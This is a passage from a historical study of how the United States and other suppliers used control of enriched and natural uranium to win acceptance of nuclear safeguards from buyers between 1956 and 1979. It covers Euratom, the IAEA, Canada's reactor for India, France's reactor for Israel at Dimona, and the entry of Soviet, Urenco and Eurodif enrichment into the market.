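The Commission's own plan of April 1956 was less hostile than this account suggests. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) wrote that, with American supply guaranteed, the technical need for an early European plant "may be deferred". It would not share diffusion technology, but it offered to enrich uranium that the Six supplied, an early proposal for toll enrichment. It also recognised that part-ownership of a plant might do more than anything else to draw the Six together, and recommended that the United States "do nothing which will prevent" them from building one. That spring,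 the United States sought to make the plant unnecessary without forbidding it. American diplomats had hardened their tone by the turn of the year. Skogmar reports that they explicitly warned the French planner Jean Monnet and his collaborators, who wanted a joint nuclear power programme, not to raise the question of an enrichment plant.

The price list of November 1956 made the European plant even harder to defend. Some Europeans suspected dumping, though the evidence that the United States sold below cost is thin. According to minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission, Libby told his colleagues that the 1955 prices were based on the estimated cost of enrichment once the American plants had finished expanding and were running steadily. He thought the actual cost might be lower. The United States had an advantage because its armed forces had needed the plants anyway, whereas a European plant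 would have had to recover its whole cost from electricity companies, starting with a market that hardly existed. The United States could therefore cover its costs at a price no newcomer could match.

Deschamps puts the American price at less than half the estimated cost of European enriched uranium. A European buyer could have escaped American inspection by waiting until at least 1962 and then paying more than twice as much for every reload. At the study group's last meeting, in May 1957, only France wanted to start building a plant. Its five partners preferred American fuel, even though the United States insisted on monitoring its use.

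The Five could have financed an alternative but turned it down, which is some of the best evidence that buyers accepted inspection because the American offer was good. But a joint plant would have come under Euratom's own controls, so the Five were not simply choosing between inspection and freedom from it. They also feared political trouble if the plant's output went into bombs, which Washington openly opposed.

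Armand changed his mind along with the others. He was one of the "three wise men" whom the Six appointed to draw up a nuclear power programme. They visited Washington in February 1957 and learned that the United States would supply Euratom on very good terms. Their report, *A Target for Euratom*, criticised the cost and electricity demand of a European enrichment plant. To avoid total dependence on the United States, they looked to natural uranium and to plutonium for fast breeder reactors, which are designed to make more fuel than they burn. France sent its partners another long memorandum in November 1957, without success.

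### From a three-country plan to Pierrelatte

By then the French were also pursuing the plant through military channels. In 1957 the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy agreed that the Germans and Italians would give money and technical support for an enrichment plant on French soil. The agreement also covered parts for nuclear weapons. General de Gaulle cancelled it when he came to power in 1958, because he did not want to bring West Germany closer to having such weapons. American secrecy and prices had little to do with this failure.

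France carried on alone. In November 1956 its government had set up an explicitly military nuclear programme and told the CEA to prepare studies for an enrichment plant. A month later the defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, told the American ambassador that almost all the important political groups now favoured producing nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. Embassy in Paris' *Memorandum for Gerard Smith* (1956). A French pilot plant with 40 diffusion stages reportedly started up in December 1957. That was enough to test the process, but producing reactor fuel would take about 1,100 stages.

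The United States also tried to make a national plant unnecessary. In May 1959 it agreed to sell France enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. SIPRI reports that from 1958 the United States also hinted several times that France might eventually get American uranium-235 for its weapons. These hints went well beyond the terms of the civil agreements. De Gaulle's government still decided in 1960 to build a diffusion plant at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley, over strong American opposition.

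The Pierrelatte plant came into operation between 1964 and 1967. It produced the highly enriched uranium for the trigger of France's first hydrogen bomb, which exploded in 1968. Cheap reactor fuel could not have prevented this, because buyers had to promise not to use the fuel for weapons. American secrecy did make Pierrelatte slower and more expensive to build. France asked for British help in 1954 and got its first enriched uranium from a full-scale plant about ten years later.

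### Secrecy and the centrifuge

Gaseous diffusion was easier to keep secret than the gas centrifuge. A centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed, so the heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones near the middle. It uses far less electricity than diffusion, and a centrifuge plant can be small. American engineers had abandoned the method during the war because their machines kept breaking down.

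The United States did little to develop the centrifuge afterwards. According to a 1960 Commission paper published by the National Security Archive (2022), the country had no foreseeable need for a centrifuge plant, expected one to be uneconomic compared with diffusion, and had limited money. Small-scale research continued at the University of Virginia. Washington already had huge diffusion plants that protected the American market, so it had little reason to invest in centrifuges that might replace them.

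In 1954, Brazil tried to buy three small centrifuges from a West German firm (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). The Western allies, who still controlled such exports from occupied Germany, blocked the sale at American urging. Brazil received the machines a few years later, after the occupation ended. Meanwhile, Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a Soviet prisoner, returned to the West and reproduced much better machines at the University of Virginia.

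In February 1960 Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, judged that a small secret centrifuge plant to enrich uranium for a few bombs "would not be too difficult" to build. It would draw about four megawatts, while a diffusion plant needed hundreds or even thousands. A highly industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden might have weapon-grade uranium in about five years. With help, a country with little industry might have it in about eight. Commission staff thought the technology was within reach of some 20 countries.

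McCone doubted that secrecy and export controls could hold for more than "a while". As a longer-term remedy, he suggested selling large amounts of cheap American reactor fuel to discourage newcomers. Burr points out that McCone did not explain how this would restrain a government that wanted weapons, and France was already showing that cheap fuel might not be enough. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official who disliked the secrecy plan, expected trouble from German companies, which might tell both governments "to go to hell" if they suspected that Washington wanted to protect its fuel monopoly.

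In July 1960 an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London to ask the three governments to keep future centrifuge work secret. The British had already classified theirs. To the Americans' surprise, the Germans were receptive, although they worried that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme, which West Germany had promised not to have. They also needed the other countries to classify their work too, because German law did not let them classify work that was public elsewhere. In October, after embarrassing leaks to the press, West Germany announced that it would classify its centrifuge work, and the Dutch followed in early 1961.

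The internal papers that Burr publishes are mostly about the spread of weapons, so it would be wrong to treat the request as a commercial manoeuvre. The request also did little to protect the fuel monopoly. The three European governments agreed to keep their research secret but did not agree to stop it, and they kept the machines they later combined in Urenco, their joint enrichment company.

### Euratom's own inspectors

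The 1958 US agreement with Euratom is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States was using its monopoly to impose as much inspection as it could. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding regarding the proposed Joint Nuclear Power Programme* (Department of State Bulletin, 1958), the Six were to have about 1,000 megawatts of American-type reactors by 1963. The United States would lend up to $135 million towards building them and supply enriched uranium for 20 years of operation.

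Euratom, not the United States, would run the inspections. Its inspectors would have much the same access as American inspectors had under the comprehensive agreements. The two sides would consult and exchange visits, and the United States could end the cooperation if Euratom did not maintain a satisfactory system. But the United States gave up the routine right to send its own people to check the material. Skogmar calls this the only time the United States accepted self-inspection of its nuclear exports. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the new IAEA, fought the concession because he expected other regions to demand the same.

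The United States made this concession while it still had a monopoly on enriched uranium. The proposed joint European plant had lost support a year earlier, Britain had little enriched uranium to sell, and France had not yet decided to build its own plant at Pierrelatte.

The documents point most clearly to European integration as the reason the United States gave up its own inspectors. Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to bind West Germany to its neighbours and saw Euratom as a way to do it. Monnet had told Strauss in April 1956 that Euratom must do its own inspecting. In return, the United States got wider coverage than a bilateral agreement could offer, because Euratom's safeguards would apply to civil nuclear material throughout the Six, including material that had not come from the United States. The French military programme remained exempt.

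Reactor sales mattered as well. Electricity cost more in Europe than in the United States, so nuclear power could compete there sooner, and the agreement describes the programme as a chance to speed up American industrial development. The wish for export orders explains the loan and the fuel guarantees well. It explains self-inspection less fully, because several of the Six had already accepted American inspectors in their own agreements. Skogmar concludes that political aims outweighed commercial ones in American policy towards Euratom.

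Fear of a European enrichment plant probably mattered less by 1958, although a 20-year fuel guarantee would have discouraged anyone from reviving the idea. The threat was more serious in 1956, when Monnet first asked for self-inspection and the Six were still studying a plant. The reactor programme went badly, partly because France under de Gaulle avoided depending on the United States. The inspection arrangement outlasted the programme, and Euratom was later in a strong position to refuse American demands to renegotiate.

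This case is consistent with the monopoly argument if the argument covers only the most a supplier can demand, since a government with other aims may ask for much less. The strictness of an agreement is therefore a poor measure of the supplier's leverage.

### Why two new plants changed so little for other buyers

A weapons programme needs very little enriched uranium by the standards of the fuel market. In a February 1960 briefing, Commission staff described a centrifuge plant that could make 500 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, which they counted as about ten weapons. Krass's figures imply closer to thirty. Producing 500 kg at 90% enrichment takes about 114,000 SWU, slightly less than one yearly reload for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. A plant that transformed a country's military position could therefore fuel only about one large power station, or several of the smaller ones of the time,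 even if it made nothing for bombs.

Military enrichment plants also had to supply their own countries' weapons programs first. Pierrelatte's highly enriched uranium went into French weapons, and Britain was seeking American uranium within two years of completing Capenhurst. Even if Britain had had fuel to export, buyers would have avoided little inspection, because Britain was writing safeguards much like the American ones into its own agreements.

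By 1966 the United States, Britain and France all knew how to build an enrichment plant, but none would share that knowledge with a country that lacked one. At the end of that year West Germany and Italy again proposed a European enrichment plant, and Britain and France both refused to give the Germans access to their diffusion technology. Britain offered a purely commercial share in a possible enlargement of its Capenhurst plant, but the Germans were not interested.

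The joint European plant was never built, but the plan for it may have helped fuel buyers more than Capenhurst or Pierrelatte did. The United States made its large fuel offer and cut its prices in 1956, while the Six were still considering whether to build the plant. Officials gave other reasons for the price cut, so the European plan was at most one cause among several. But the plant was meant to supply power stations across six countries, and Smith and Strauss both weighed the plan against the price of American fuel. These records contain no sign that Capenhurst or Pierrelatte had a similar effect.

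Western Europe kept buying enriched uranium from the United States. By the time of a hearing in the 93rd U.S. Congress (1973–1974), American law allowed the transfer of 215,000 kg of uranium-235 to Euratom, more than ten times what Eisenhower had first offered to the whole world. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission was asking for permission to send 368,000 kg more.

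## Natural-uranium reactors and the search for common supplier rules, 1956–1963

The American monopoly covered only enriched uranium. A government that disliked American terms could choose a natural-uranium reactor and get the uranium, the moderator and a workable design outside the United States. Canada, South Africa, Australia and the Belgian Congo mined uranium, Norway sold heavy water, and Britain, Canada and France had their own natural-uranium reactors.

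Uranium was also getting easier to buy. In the progress report that Lay circulated for the year to June 1959, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission described a worldwide surplus. They wrote that uranium was becoming an ordinary commodity, which made it increasingly difficult to get sellers to agree on safeguards.

A plutonium-producing reactor needed little uranium to start. Officials from five supplier countries put the minimum at seven short tons (about 6.4 tonnes). Canada's NRX research reactor, which ran on natural uranium and heavy water, made about 9 kg of plutonium a year, and Canadian officials assumed that a weapon needed 10 kg.

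### What four buyers agreed to

Between 1956 and 1959 four governments arranged to get natural-uranium reactors from sellers that had no enrichment monopoly.

| Buyer and reactor | Seller | Inspection that came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 200-megawatt power station | Britain | Euratom's inspectors |
| Japan, 150-megawatt power station | Britain | Safeguards under the British–Japanese agreement, but none, by Ozga's account, on the natural uranium itself |
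| India, research reactor | Canada | India's own records and yearly count, with a joint audit if Canada asked for one |
| Israel, research reactor at Dimona | France | None, only a promise of peaceful use |

Italy and Japan accepted inspection although neither needed enriched uranium for these plants. Italy belonged to Euratom, and Britain and the other main suppliers accepted in 1959 that only Euratom could inspect exports to its members.

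Japan went further than its suppliers required. In the autumn of 1958 it offered to let the IAEA take over the inspections under its agreement with the United States. It also asked the agency for fuel for a 10-megawatt research reactor, and Canada gave the agency three tons of natural uranium to supply it. This was the first reactor fuel that the IAEA transferred under its own safeguards. Japan's willingness to invite inspectors to a reactor that used no American fuel supports the explanation that some buyers found inspection only a small burden, although Japan may have wanted to please the United States, from which it expected to buy much more.

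The British stations were not a lasting alternative for electricity companies. By mid-1959 Britain had sold only these two, and American officials thought its exports were suffering because it had nothing more promising than the gas-cooled type to offer. When the Italian group SENN invited bids from American, British, French and Canadian manufacturers, an American company won. The United States was also letting customers pay later for their enriched fuel, which the British complained put them at an unfair disadvantage. The alternative to American fuel was therefore getting worse for buyers that wanted cheap power, but the price of electricity mattered much less to a government that wanted a research reactor or plutonium.

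Canada had agreed in 1956 to help India build an NRX-type reactor, but the two governments did not settle how to check its fuel until February 1960, when the reactor was almost finished. A Canadian diplomat showed the terms in confidence to an American official, who wrote them down in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India could also put its own elements in the reactor. India promised to use the Canadian material, and any plutonium made from it, only for peaceful purposes. The Indian Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the elements once a year. If Canada asked, the two countries would jointly carry out an audit and write the report.

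The audit would cover only plutonium from the Canadian fuel elements. According to the same letter that set out these terms, this was impossible because nobody could distinguish that plutonium from the plutonium produced by the Indian elements. Instead, India could offer Canada an equivalent amount at a fair market price.

The American official replied that he thought Canada had no safeguards. The diplomat, speaking off the record, did not defend the terms. He said that the president of Canada's atomic energy company had negotiated them with Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, before the Canadian foreign ministry knew. He also said that if Canada had insisted on stricter terms, India would have finished the reactor alone and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel. Canada feared that the reactor would then fail and damage Canadian prestige.

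Canada had staked its reputation on the project and India could do without Canadian fuel, so India had most of the leverage. The American official objected that when his government found safeguards missing from an agreement, it added them the next time the buyer needed a fuel contract or an amendment. That method works only if the buyer has to return to the supplier, and India did not have to. It used plutonium from this reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

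Israel got the freest terms. In 1957 France agreed to supply a heavy-water reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and helped with an underground reprocessing plant. France required a promise of peaceful use but no inspection. When de Gaulle's government asked for international inspection in 1960, Israel refused, and French companies finished their work without it. Norway had sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water with a right to inspect, but inspected only once, in 1961. Israel needed no American fuel for the reactor, but it let American officials make short visits to Dimona during the 1960s because of its relations with Washington.

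Israel had accepted American inspection of its small enriched-uranium reactor, which had little military use, under the 1955 agreement. It was able to keep inspectors out of its natural-uranium reactor, which could make plutonium for bombs, because France was willing to sell without inspection. Britain required inspection, at least for reactors, so Italy and Japan gained little freedom by choosing natural uranium.

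### What France asked for accepting control

France was a buyer of uranium as well as a seller of reactors. In the spring of 1957 it resumed talks with Canada about buying natural uranium. According to Bertrand Goldschmidt's later account, the French would accept Canadian control if Canada charged less than the price of uranium sold without controls. Canada refused to sell on those terms.

This is rare evidence about *c*, the cost of inspection to a buyer. The French evidently objected to inspection but were willing to accept it in return for a discount. We therefore know that *c* was greater than zero for France, but we cannot put a number on it without the size of the discount.

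France would probably have wanted more than the terms of the bargain in return for opening its whole programme to inspection. It had its own mines, so it could have burned Canadian uranium under inspection and kept French uranium for weapons. Inspecting imported uranium does little to constrain a weapons programme that has uninspected uranium to use instead. Full-scope safeguards would have covered the French uranium too, and so would have constrained France much more.

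Canada had a reason not to offer France a discount for accepting inspection. Other buyers could then have asked for one too, and Canada wanted inspection to be an ordinary condition of sale.

In September 1958 Canadian officials wrote in *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports* that they doubted any buyer would accept safeguards voluntarily as a matter of principle. They wrote that some had accepted them "lacking any alternative means of obtaining nuclear materials", but that India, Sweden and France had cut back their programmes or begun expensive production of their own rather than buy material that came with inspection.

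The Canadians' remark about lacking alternatives states the monopoly argument as plainly as any official did at the time, but they were writing mainly about natural uranium, which several countries sold. If buyers of natural uranium had no alternative, it was because the main sellers asked for similar terms.

### How strict inspection should be

From late 1957 officials discussed a "common front" of shared rules for the five most important Western suppliers: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Africa. During 1958 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed that each would write a paper on the safeguards it wanted. They disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be, which delayed the wider plan.

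The Canadian paper argues for a light safeguards system. It compares methods by the share of its plutonium a country could divert without inspectors noticing. An audit of operating records alone might miss anything below 25%. Adding spot checks by travelling inspectors could probably lower that to between 5% and 10%. A large resident staff at each site might lower it to 2% or 3%, but would be expensive and irritate the host country.

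They then applied these margins to a large power reactor of the type Canada was designing, which would make 185 kg of plutonium a year. At 5%, a country could divert about 9 kg a year, nearly enough for a weapon on the Canadian assumption. At 10%, it could divert enough for almost two. Even with resident inspectors who caught any diversion above 2%, it could collect enough for a weapon in less than three years. At the much smaller NRX, a 5% margin would let it collect enough for one weapon in about 20 years.

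The Canadians recommended audits and spot checks anyway. They thought that a government set on making weapons would be more likely to seize its reactors openly than to steal plutonium little by little. No inspector could prevent a seizure, so a supplier with serious doubts about a country's good faith should refuse to sell to it at all. Canada was then helping to build the Indian reactor, though the same paper named India among the countries avoiding safeguards. Canada expected the system to cost only $10,000 to $20,000 a year, mostly for travel, and to pay for it itself.

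The Canadians wanted the first safeguards system to be as mild as security allowed, mainly for commercial and political reasons. They expected many buyers to accept safeguards at first to get their programmes started, but to try to escape them if the checks proved onerous. They also expected uninspected sources of material to appear in time, which would put every seller under pressure to relax its terms. They concluded that safeguards would last only if buyers came to think them desirable in themselves.

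In the inequality A − c ≥ B, Canada expected B to rise and wanted to lower c before that happened. Inspection may have been light partly because some suppliers knew they could not impose anything harsher, which complicates the explanation that buyers accepted inspection because it was a small burden.

The talks continued in Ottawa on 5 and 6 November 1958. J. Robert Schaetzel, who handled atomic energy at the State Department, sent the American and Canadian records of that meeting to a colleague under the title *Safeguards over the Exports of Nuclear Materials* (1958).

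### The London conclusions

Representatives of all five suppliers met in London from 26 February to 3 March 1959. Their conclusions, recorded in *Five-Power Discussions* (1959), did not bind their governments. The representatives agreed that every supplier, at least in the West, must apply safeguards of a common standard, because otherwise countries that required inspection would lose sales to countries that did not. Each of the five reserved the right to reconsider applying safeguards to its own exports if such a common front proved impossible.

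They wanted exporters to sell certain "trigger items" only under an agreement that included safeguards. These items were natural uranium, fissile material, complete reactors and enrichment equipment. Fuel fabrication and reprocessing services would also trigger safeguards, even if the customer owned the uranium.

Inspection would be lighter than the American power agreements allowed. The five expected to visit reactors below 10 megawatts once a year, those between 10 and 40 megawatts three times, and those between 40 and 100 megawatts six times. They ruled out resident inspectors for all of these. Stricter rules for large power stations and reprocessing plants could wait until such facilities came under safeguards, which the five did not expect for some years. They said they were trying "to buy time" until East and West could agree on wider controls, and were not aiming for a foolproof system.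 Canada had recommended a similar approach.

The rules had several gaps. Exporting a reprocessing plant would not in itself trigger safeguards, which became important when West Germany sold such technology to Brazil in the 1970s. The Canadian delegate pointed out that an industrial country with its own uranium could buy a reactor design and build the reactor without inspection. The British and Americans answered that nobody could control the export of information.

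Canada and the United States proposed letting each supplier sell a country up to 1¼ short tons of natural uranium without safeguards, in lots of no more than 250 pounds, if the buyer promised not to use it as reactor fuel. A country that bought the full amount from all eight possible suppliers would have ten short tons, more than the seven needed to start a reactor. The delegates also considered a central register of sales, which would have capped the total from all suppliers at seven short tons.

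The suppliers could not agree on controls for heavy water. There was a good case for controlling it, because it had only nuclear uses and allowed a reactor to produce plutonium with an unusually small fuel charge. South Africa, which planned to produce heavy water, declined to take a position until it knew what Norway, India and Egypt would do.

### A front with conditions

According to Lay's report, by June 1959 all the major Western uranium producers except France had said they would insist on inspection if their competitors did, though none had made a commitment. France supported the kind of system the others wanted for the IAEA but would not promise to apply safeguards to its own sales.

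South Africa, one of the largest producers, opposed safeguards on natural uranium for most of this period. According to DFAT's *Cablegram from Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1959), Schaetzel told Australian diplomats in April 1959 that the South African cabinet had decided to support the London arrangements in principle. He also thought a common policy would help each government resist its own mining companies. But when the Western suppliers met again in December 1960, South Africa was still asking for looser rules. It wanted the IAEA to apply safeguards to natural uranium only after a country had received ten tonnes, more than one and a half times the minimum charge of a reactor. The American delegates were ready to support the higher limit, provided that inspection could still begin once a reactor had produced 200 grams of plutonium.

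Australia hesitated too. In May 1959, officials in its Prime Minister's Department saw no need to commit yet. They feared that producers of raw materials would bear more than their share of the lost business, and they advised ministers not to be "soft-hearted or trusting" about it (Prime Minister's Department, 1959). Australia agreed to a common front with the United States in September 1960. Five months later, its cabinet wanted to consider selling uranium directly to Japan to reduce the harm that safeguards might do to its exports, according to the editors' notes to a Department of External Affairs brief (1959).

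The Soviet Union gave no clear answer. In October and November 1959, the British physicist John Cockcroft and the American physicist Isidor Rabi asked Vasily Emelyanov, a senior Soviet nuclear official, for his views. Emelyanov accepted the principle of control. But he thought that a power station needed no inspection unless the buyer also had a reprocessing plant, and that safeguards in India, which could probably build its own power station, would have to be voluntary. He stressed that he was speaking only for himself, and Cockcroft's impression was that Emelyanov had no authority to act on the subject.

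The British Embassy (1959) sent Cockcroft's notes to the State Department that December and warned that Britain could not promise to keep its safeguards policy unless every leading supplier, including the Soviet Union, refrained from large exports without inspection. India was about to invite bids for a power station, and Britain wanted to know soon whether it would have to compete with a Soviet offer without conditions.

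These talks took place while the United States still had its monopoly on enriched uranium. One reason for them was that the monopoly did not extend to natural uranium, where the Americans needed other governments' cooperation. But the American official who learned of the Indian terms in 1960 expected the trouble to spread to enriched-uranium reactors. If other countries softened their conditions on natural-uranium reactors, he said, American manufacturers would press Washington to do the same for theirs. He doubted that the United States could "hold the line on enriched". This was one official's opinion, but it shows how competition in reactors could weaken a monopoly in fuel. Buyers chose a reactor and its fuel together, so an American company that lost the reactor sale gained nothing from the fuel monopoly.

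### Moving inspection to the IAEA

The five suppliers wanted the IAEA to run the inspections wherever it could. They thought a single inspectorate would keep standards uniform and that buyers might accept it more readily than officials from the country that had sold them the reactor, but many buyers did not.

David Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's statute and then spent 25 years on its staff, describes the resistance to the agency's safeguards in *Nuclear Safeguards* (2007). The Soviet Union called them a "spider's web" that would trap developing countries. India distrusted international controls on its young nuclear programme, and several West European governments saw the IAEA as a threat to Euratom.

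The agency's Board of Governors provisionally approved a first set of rules in spring 1960. Sixteen of its 23 members voted for them, including France and South Africa, and none voted against. The three Soviet-bloc members, India and Ceylon abstained, and Indonesia and the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria) did not take part. The State Department explained the dispute to American embassies in *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960). India said it would accept a system that applied to everyone, but not one aimed only at countries that needed help. It also argued that uranium and equipment were now ordinary commercial goods and needed no safeguards.

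The rules covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. The United States had wanted at least nominal safeguards on every reactor, but the Board exempted some of the smallest. After the Board's final approval in 1961, inspectors had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The host government could choose their point of entry and their routes, and have its own officials accompany them everywhere.

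With an agreed system in place, the United States could ask its customers to accept the agency's inspectors in place of American ones. From 1961 to 1963, officials in the Kennedy administration debated whether to persuade customers to do this or to make it a condition of supply.

In October 1962, American diplomats in Brussels told Euratom about the coercive option, and John Erlewine sent Washington the record (*IAEA Safeguards*, 1962). Under this option, a buyer would have to accept IAEA inspection of everything the agency's system could then cover. When the system grew to include larger plants, the buyer would have to discuss extending inspection to them, and either side could end the agreement if those talks failed. Washington did not intend to apply the policy to Britain, Euratom or Euratom's members.

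The Americans argued that IAEA inspectors could reassure everyone, while American inspectors could reassure only the United States. They also argued that the agency would gain experience that might be useful if the great powers ever agreed to disarm. But many countries were plainly unwilling to accept IAEA inspection. Some thought the agency too political or doubted its competence, some would not admit inspectors from hostile countries, and some feared that inspections would expose their commercial secrets. If the United States insisted, these countries might turn to suppliers that did not require IAEA inspection, or give up worthwhile projects.

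A Euratom official, Mr Foch, replied that the United States was the only substantial supplier, but agreed that insisting on safeguards could drive buyers elsewhere. The Americans said the system seemed to need all suppliers to require IAEA safeguards, and asked whether they would. Foch did not think so. Euratom was itself a possible exporter and preferred to remain free to decide its own terms.

The administration settled on persuasion as the general rule because so many governments had misgivings. The choice suggests that officials saw a limit to what they could demand in return for American supply. They never considered dropping inspection, and told Euratom that adequate safeguards would remain a condition of supply whatever they decided. They doubted only that they could also dictate who did the inspecting, which was the more sensitive question for governments such as India's.

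Persuasion became easier in 1963, when the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to fully support IAEA safeguards. Fischer attributes this to better relations after the Cuban missile crisis, the quarrel with China and, above all, worry about West Germany's nuclear programme. None of these concerned the uranium market. The Board could now extend the rules to larger reactors, and Canada, Britain and the United States began to let the IAEA take over inspections of the reactors they were supplying to Japan, India and others.

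In 1960 American officials orally assured Australia, an ally, that they would not press it to transfer safeguards to the IAEA, but by 1966 they were doing so. In *Minute from Plimsoll to Hasluck* (1966), James Plimsoll, who headed the foreign ministry, advised his minister to recommend that the cabinet accept the request. He saw no chance that Washington would change its mind, and warned that delay might harm the two countries' close cooperation in atomic energy. He was not worried about fuel, and the Australian Atomic Energy Commission thought it most unlikely that any new plant would depend on American material that could not be replaced from other sources. In March 1966 the cabinet put off its decision until the Defence Department could advise whether IAEA inspection would restrict a future Australian weapons programme.

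## The Soviet Union and Europe enter the enrichment market, 1968–1979

In 1968, Western electricity companies could buy large quantities of enriched uranium only from the United States. By 1979, the Soviet Union was enriching uranium for much of Western Europe, the centrifuge company Urenco had begun deliveries, and a large French-led plant was starting up. Other governments created this competition, but the United States made it easier for them to sell when it tightened its own terms in 1973 and stopped taking orders in 1974. Buyers who had accepted inspection only because they had no other seller could now look for one that required less inspection.

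### Enrichment for a fee

Until 1964 the US government owned all the enriched uranium in the country, and it sold or leased fuel to foreign customers. Congress then permitted private ownership and authorised the Atomic Energy Commission to enrich customers' own uranium for a fee (toll enrichment) from 1969, so a foreign utility could buy its uranium from a mine in Canada or South Africa.

According to *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (Montange 1986), most customers then chose a "requirements contract", under which the Commission promised to meet a particular reactor's needs up to a set amount. The customer promised not to use another enricher for that reactor, but did not have to take a minimum quantity. In September 1967 the Commission set its price at $26 per SWU, so enriching a yearly reload for a 1,000-megawatt reactor cost about $3 million.

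The law limited what the Commission could charge. In 1969 President Nixon asked it to run the plants more like a business, so that the government could later sell them. The Commission proposed a price that included a profit. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, advised that the law did not permit this, and in 1970 Congress rewrote the law so that the price could only recover the government's costs. The law Montange describes contradicts his claim that the monopoly let the United States set prices freely.

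A seller that cannot charge the full value of its market position may still get some of that value by attaching political conditions to the sale. *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, an MIT study (Neff and Jacoby 1979), calls these conditions the "sovereign" cost of a purchase.

### The Soviet Union sells to the West

The Soviet Union made its first sale to France. The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, signed an enrichment contract with the Soviet export agency in early 1971, according to Rosatom's *Contracts with French Accent*, a Russian company history. The first delivery followed in 1973.

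France, which had tried hardest to escape dependence on American fuel, was the first Western country to buy from the Soviet Union. It did not buy through Euratom's supply agency, although the Euratom treaty gave the agency the exclusive right to contract for nuclear materials. The European Court of Justice ruled against France, but the ruling had little effect.

Accounts differ on how quickly others followed. Neff and Jacoby write that European utilities began signing Soviet contracts in 1970. But Dixon Hoyle, an official of the American commission, told Congress in June 1973 that the Soviet Union had signed only one sale, though it was becoming "increasingly aggressive" in looking for more (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Proposed Amendment to EURATOM Cooperation Act of 1958*, 1973). Hoyle spoke closer to the events, and *The Soviet uranium industry and exports of nuclear materials and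 services* dates the first contract to 1971, not 1970.

By the end of 1976 the Soviet Union had many more customers. *Enrichment Supply and Technology Outside the United States* (Levin and Blumkin, 1977) compiled the contracts from public reports. Levin and Blumkin worked for Union Carbide, which ran enrichment plants for the US government.

| Buyer | Soviet enrichment under contract (million SWU) | Delivery |
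|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 6.2 | 1976–1990 |
| Spain | 5.1 | 1978–1986 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 1976–1983 |
| France | 3.5 | 1979–1983 |
| Belgium | 1.3 | 1979–1985 |
| Austria | 1.3 | 1978–1987 |
| United Kingdom | 1.0 | 1981–1990 |
| Finland | 0.6 | 1978–1986 |
| Sweden | 0.6 | 1979–1982 |

The total of 23.5 million SWU would enrich about 200 yearly reloads for large reactors. Six of the nine buyers were also partners in Urenco or the French-led Eurodif, and they needed fuel before those companies could supply enough.

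The Soviet Union competed mainly on commercial terms. The GAO reported in 1975 that it set its prices to be slightly below the American price, then $42.10 per SWU, and that customers found its other conditions more flexible. Neff and Jacoby still found Soviet prices slightly below American ones in 1979.

### Urenco and the centrifuge

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had kept their centrifuge research secret at American request since 1960. At the end of 1968 they announced that they would combine their research. The Treaty of Almelo, which they signed in March 1970, set up Urenco to sell enrichment and a sister company, Centec, to develop the centrifuges.

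By early 1977 Urenco had only three pilot plants, two at Almelo in the Netherlands and one at Capenhurst, the site of Britain's diffusion plant. Together they could perform 64,000 SWU a year, enough for a little over half of one large reactor's reload. Each partner was still testing its own centrifuge design. Two demonstration plants of 200,000 SWU a year each were due in 1979, and Urenco planned to reach 2.1 million SWU a year by 1982 and 10 million by 1985. It could add centrifuges in stages, so it could slow its expansion if orders did not come. By 1977 some reports already put the 10 million target back to 1988.

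The three governments controlled the technology through a Joint Committee. According to SIPRI, the committee decided on safeguards, plant locations, cooperation with other countries and technology transfers. Each government had a veto, so in principle the strictest of the three could set the terms.

A sale to Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested this arrangement. Urenco had agreed to supply 2 million SWU, with deliveries from 1981. The Dutch parliament asked for special rules on storing the plutonium that the fuel would produce, and Dutch approval also seemed to depend on Brazil's joining the treaty. But the Dutch did not ask for inspection of all Brazil's nuclear activities, which American law had required of new customers since 1978. West Germany and Britain did not want to negotiate tighter terms, and the partners had still not settled the matter at the start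 of 1979.

Urenco's contracts with West German and Swiss customers required government approval before a buyer could pass the material to anyone else. Urenco could end a contract if the customer defaulted or went bankrupt, and disputes went to arbitration.

### Eurodif and Tricastin

France still wanted a large diffusion plant and, as in the 1950s, looked for partners to share the cost and guarantee sales. The CEA set up a study group with organisations from Belgium, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the three Urenco countries. The Urenco countries left in May 1973, and the others formed a company, Eurodif, later that year. Eurodif began building the plant at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, in July 1974.

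Sweden withdrew from Eurodif in 1974. It already had American and Soviet contracts and was unsure how far its nuclear programme would grow. Iran took over Sweden's 10% share in 1975 through Sofidif, a holding company it owned jointly with France. Levin and Blumkin give the Eurodif shares in early 1977 as France 28%, Italy 25%, Sofidif 25%, Belgium 11% and Spain 11%. France also owned 60% of Sofidif, which brought its total interest in Eurodif to about 43%. By 1983 SIPRI put the French interest at 50.3% and the Italian one at 17.5%.

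Tricastin was much larger than Urenco's plants. It used the proven French diffusion process and was to reach 10.8 million SWU a year in 1982, enough for more than 90 large reactors. Partners would take output roughly in proportion to their shares, and Eurodif could sell the rest. By early 1977 it had sold 11.5 million SWU to outsiders. Japan bought 10 million of this, and Switzerland and West Germany bought the remainder. Eurodif's contracts with these three countries reserved a right to approve any transfer of the material to others.

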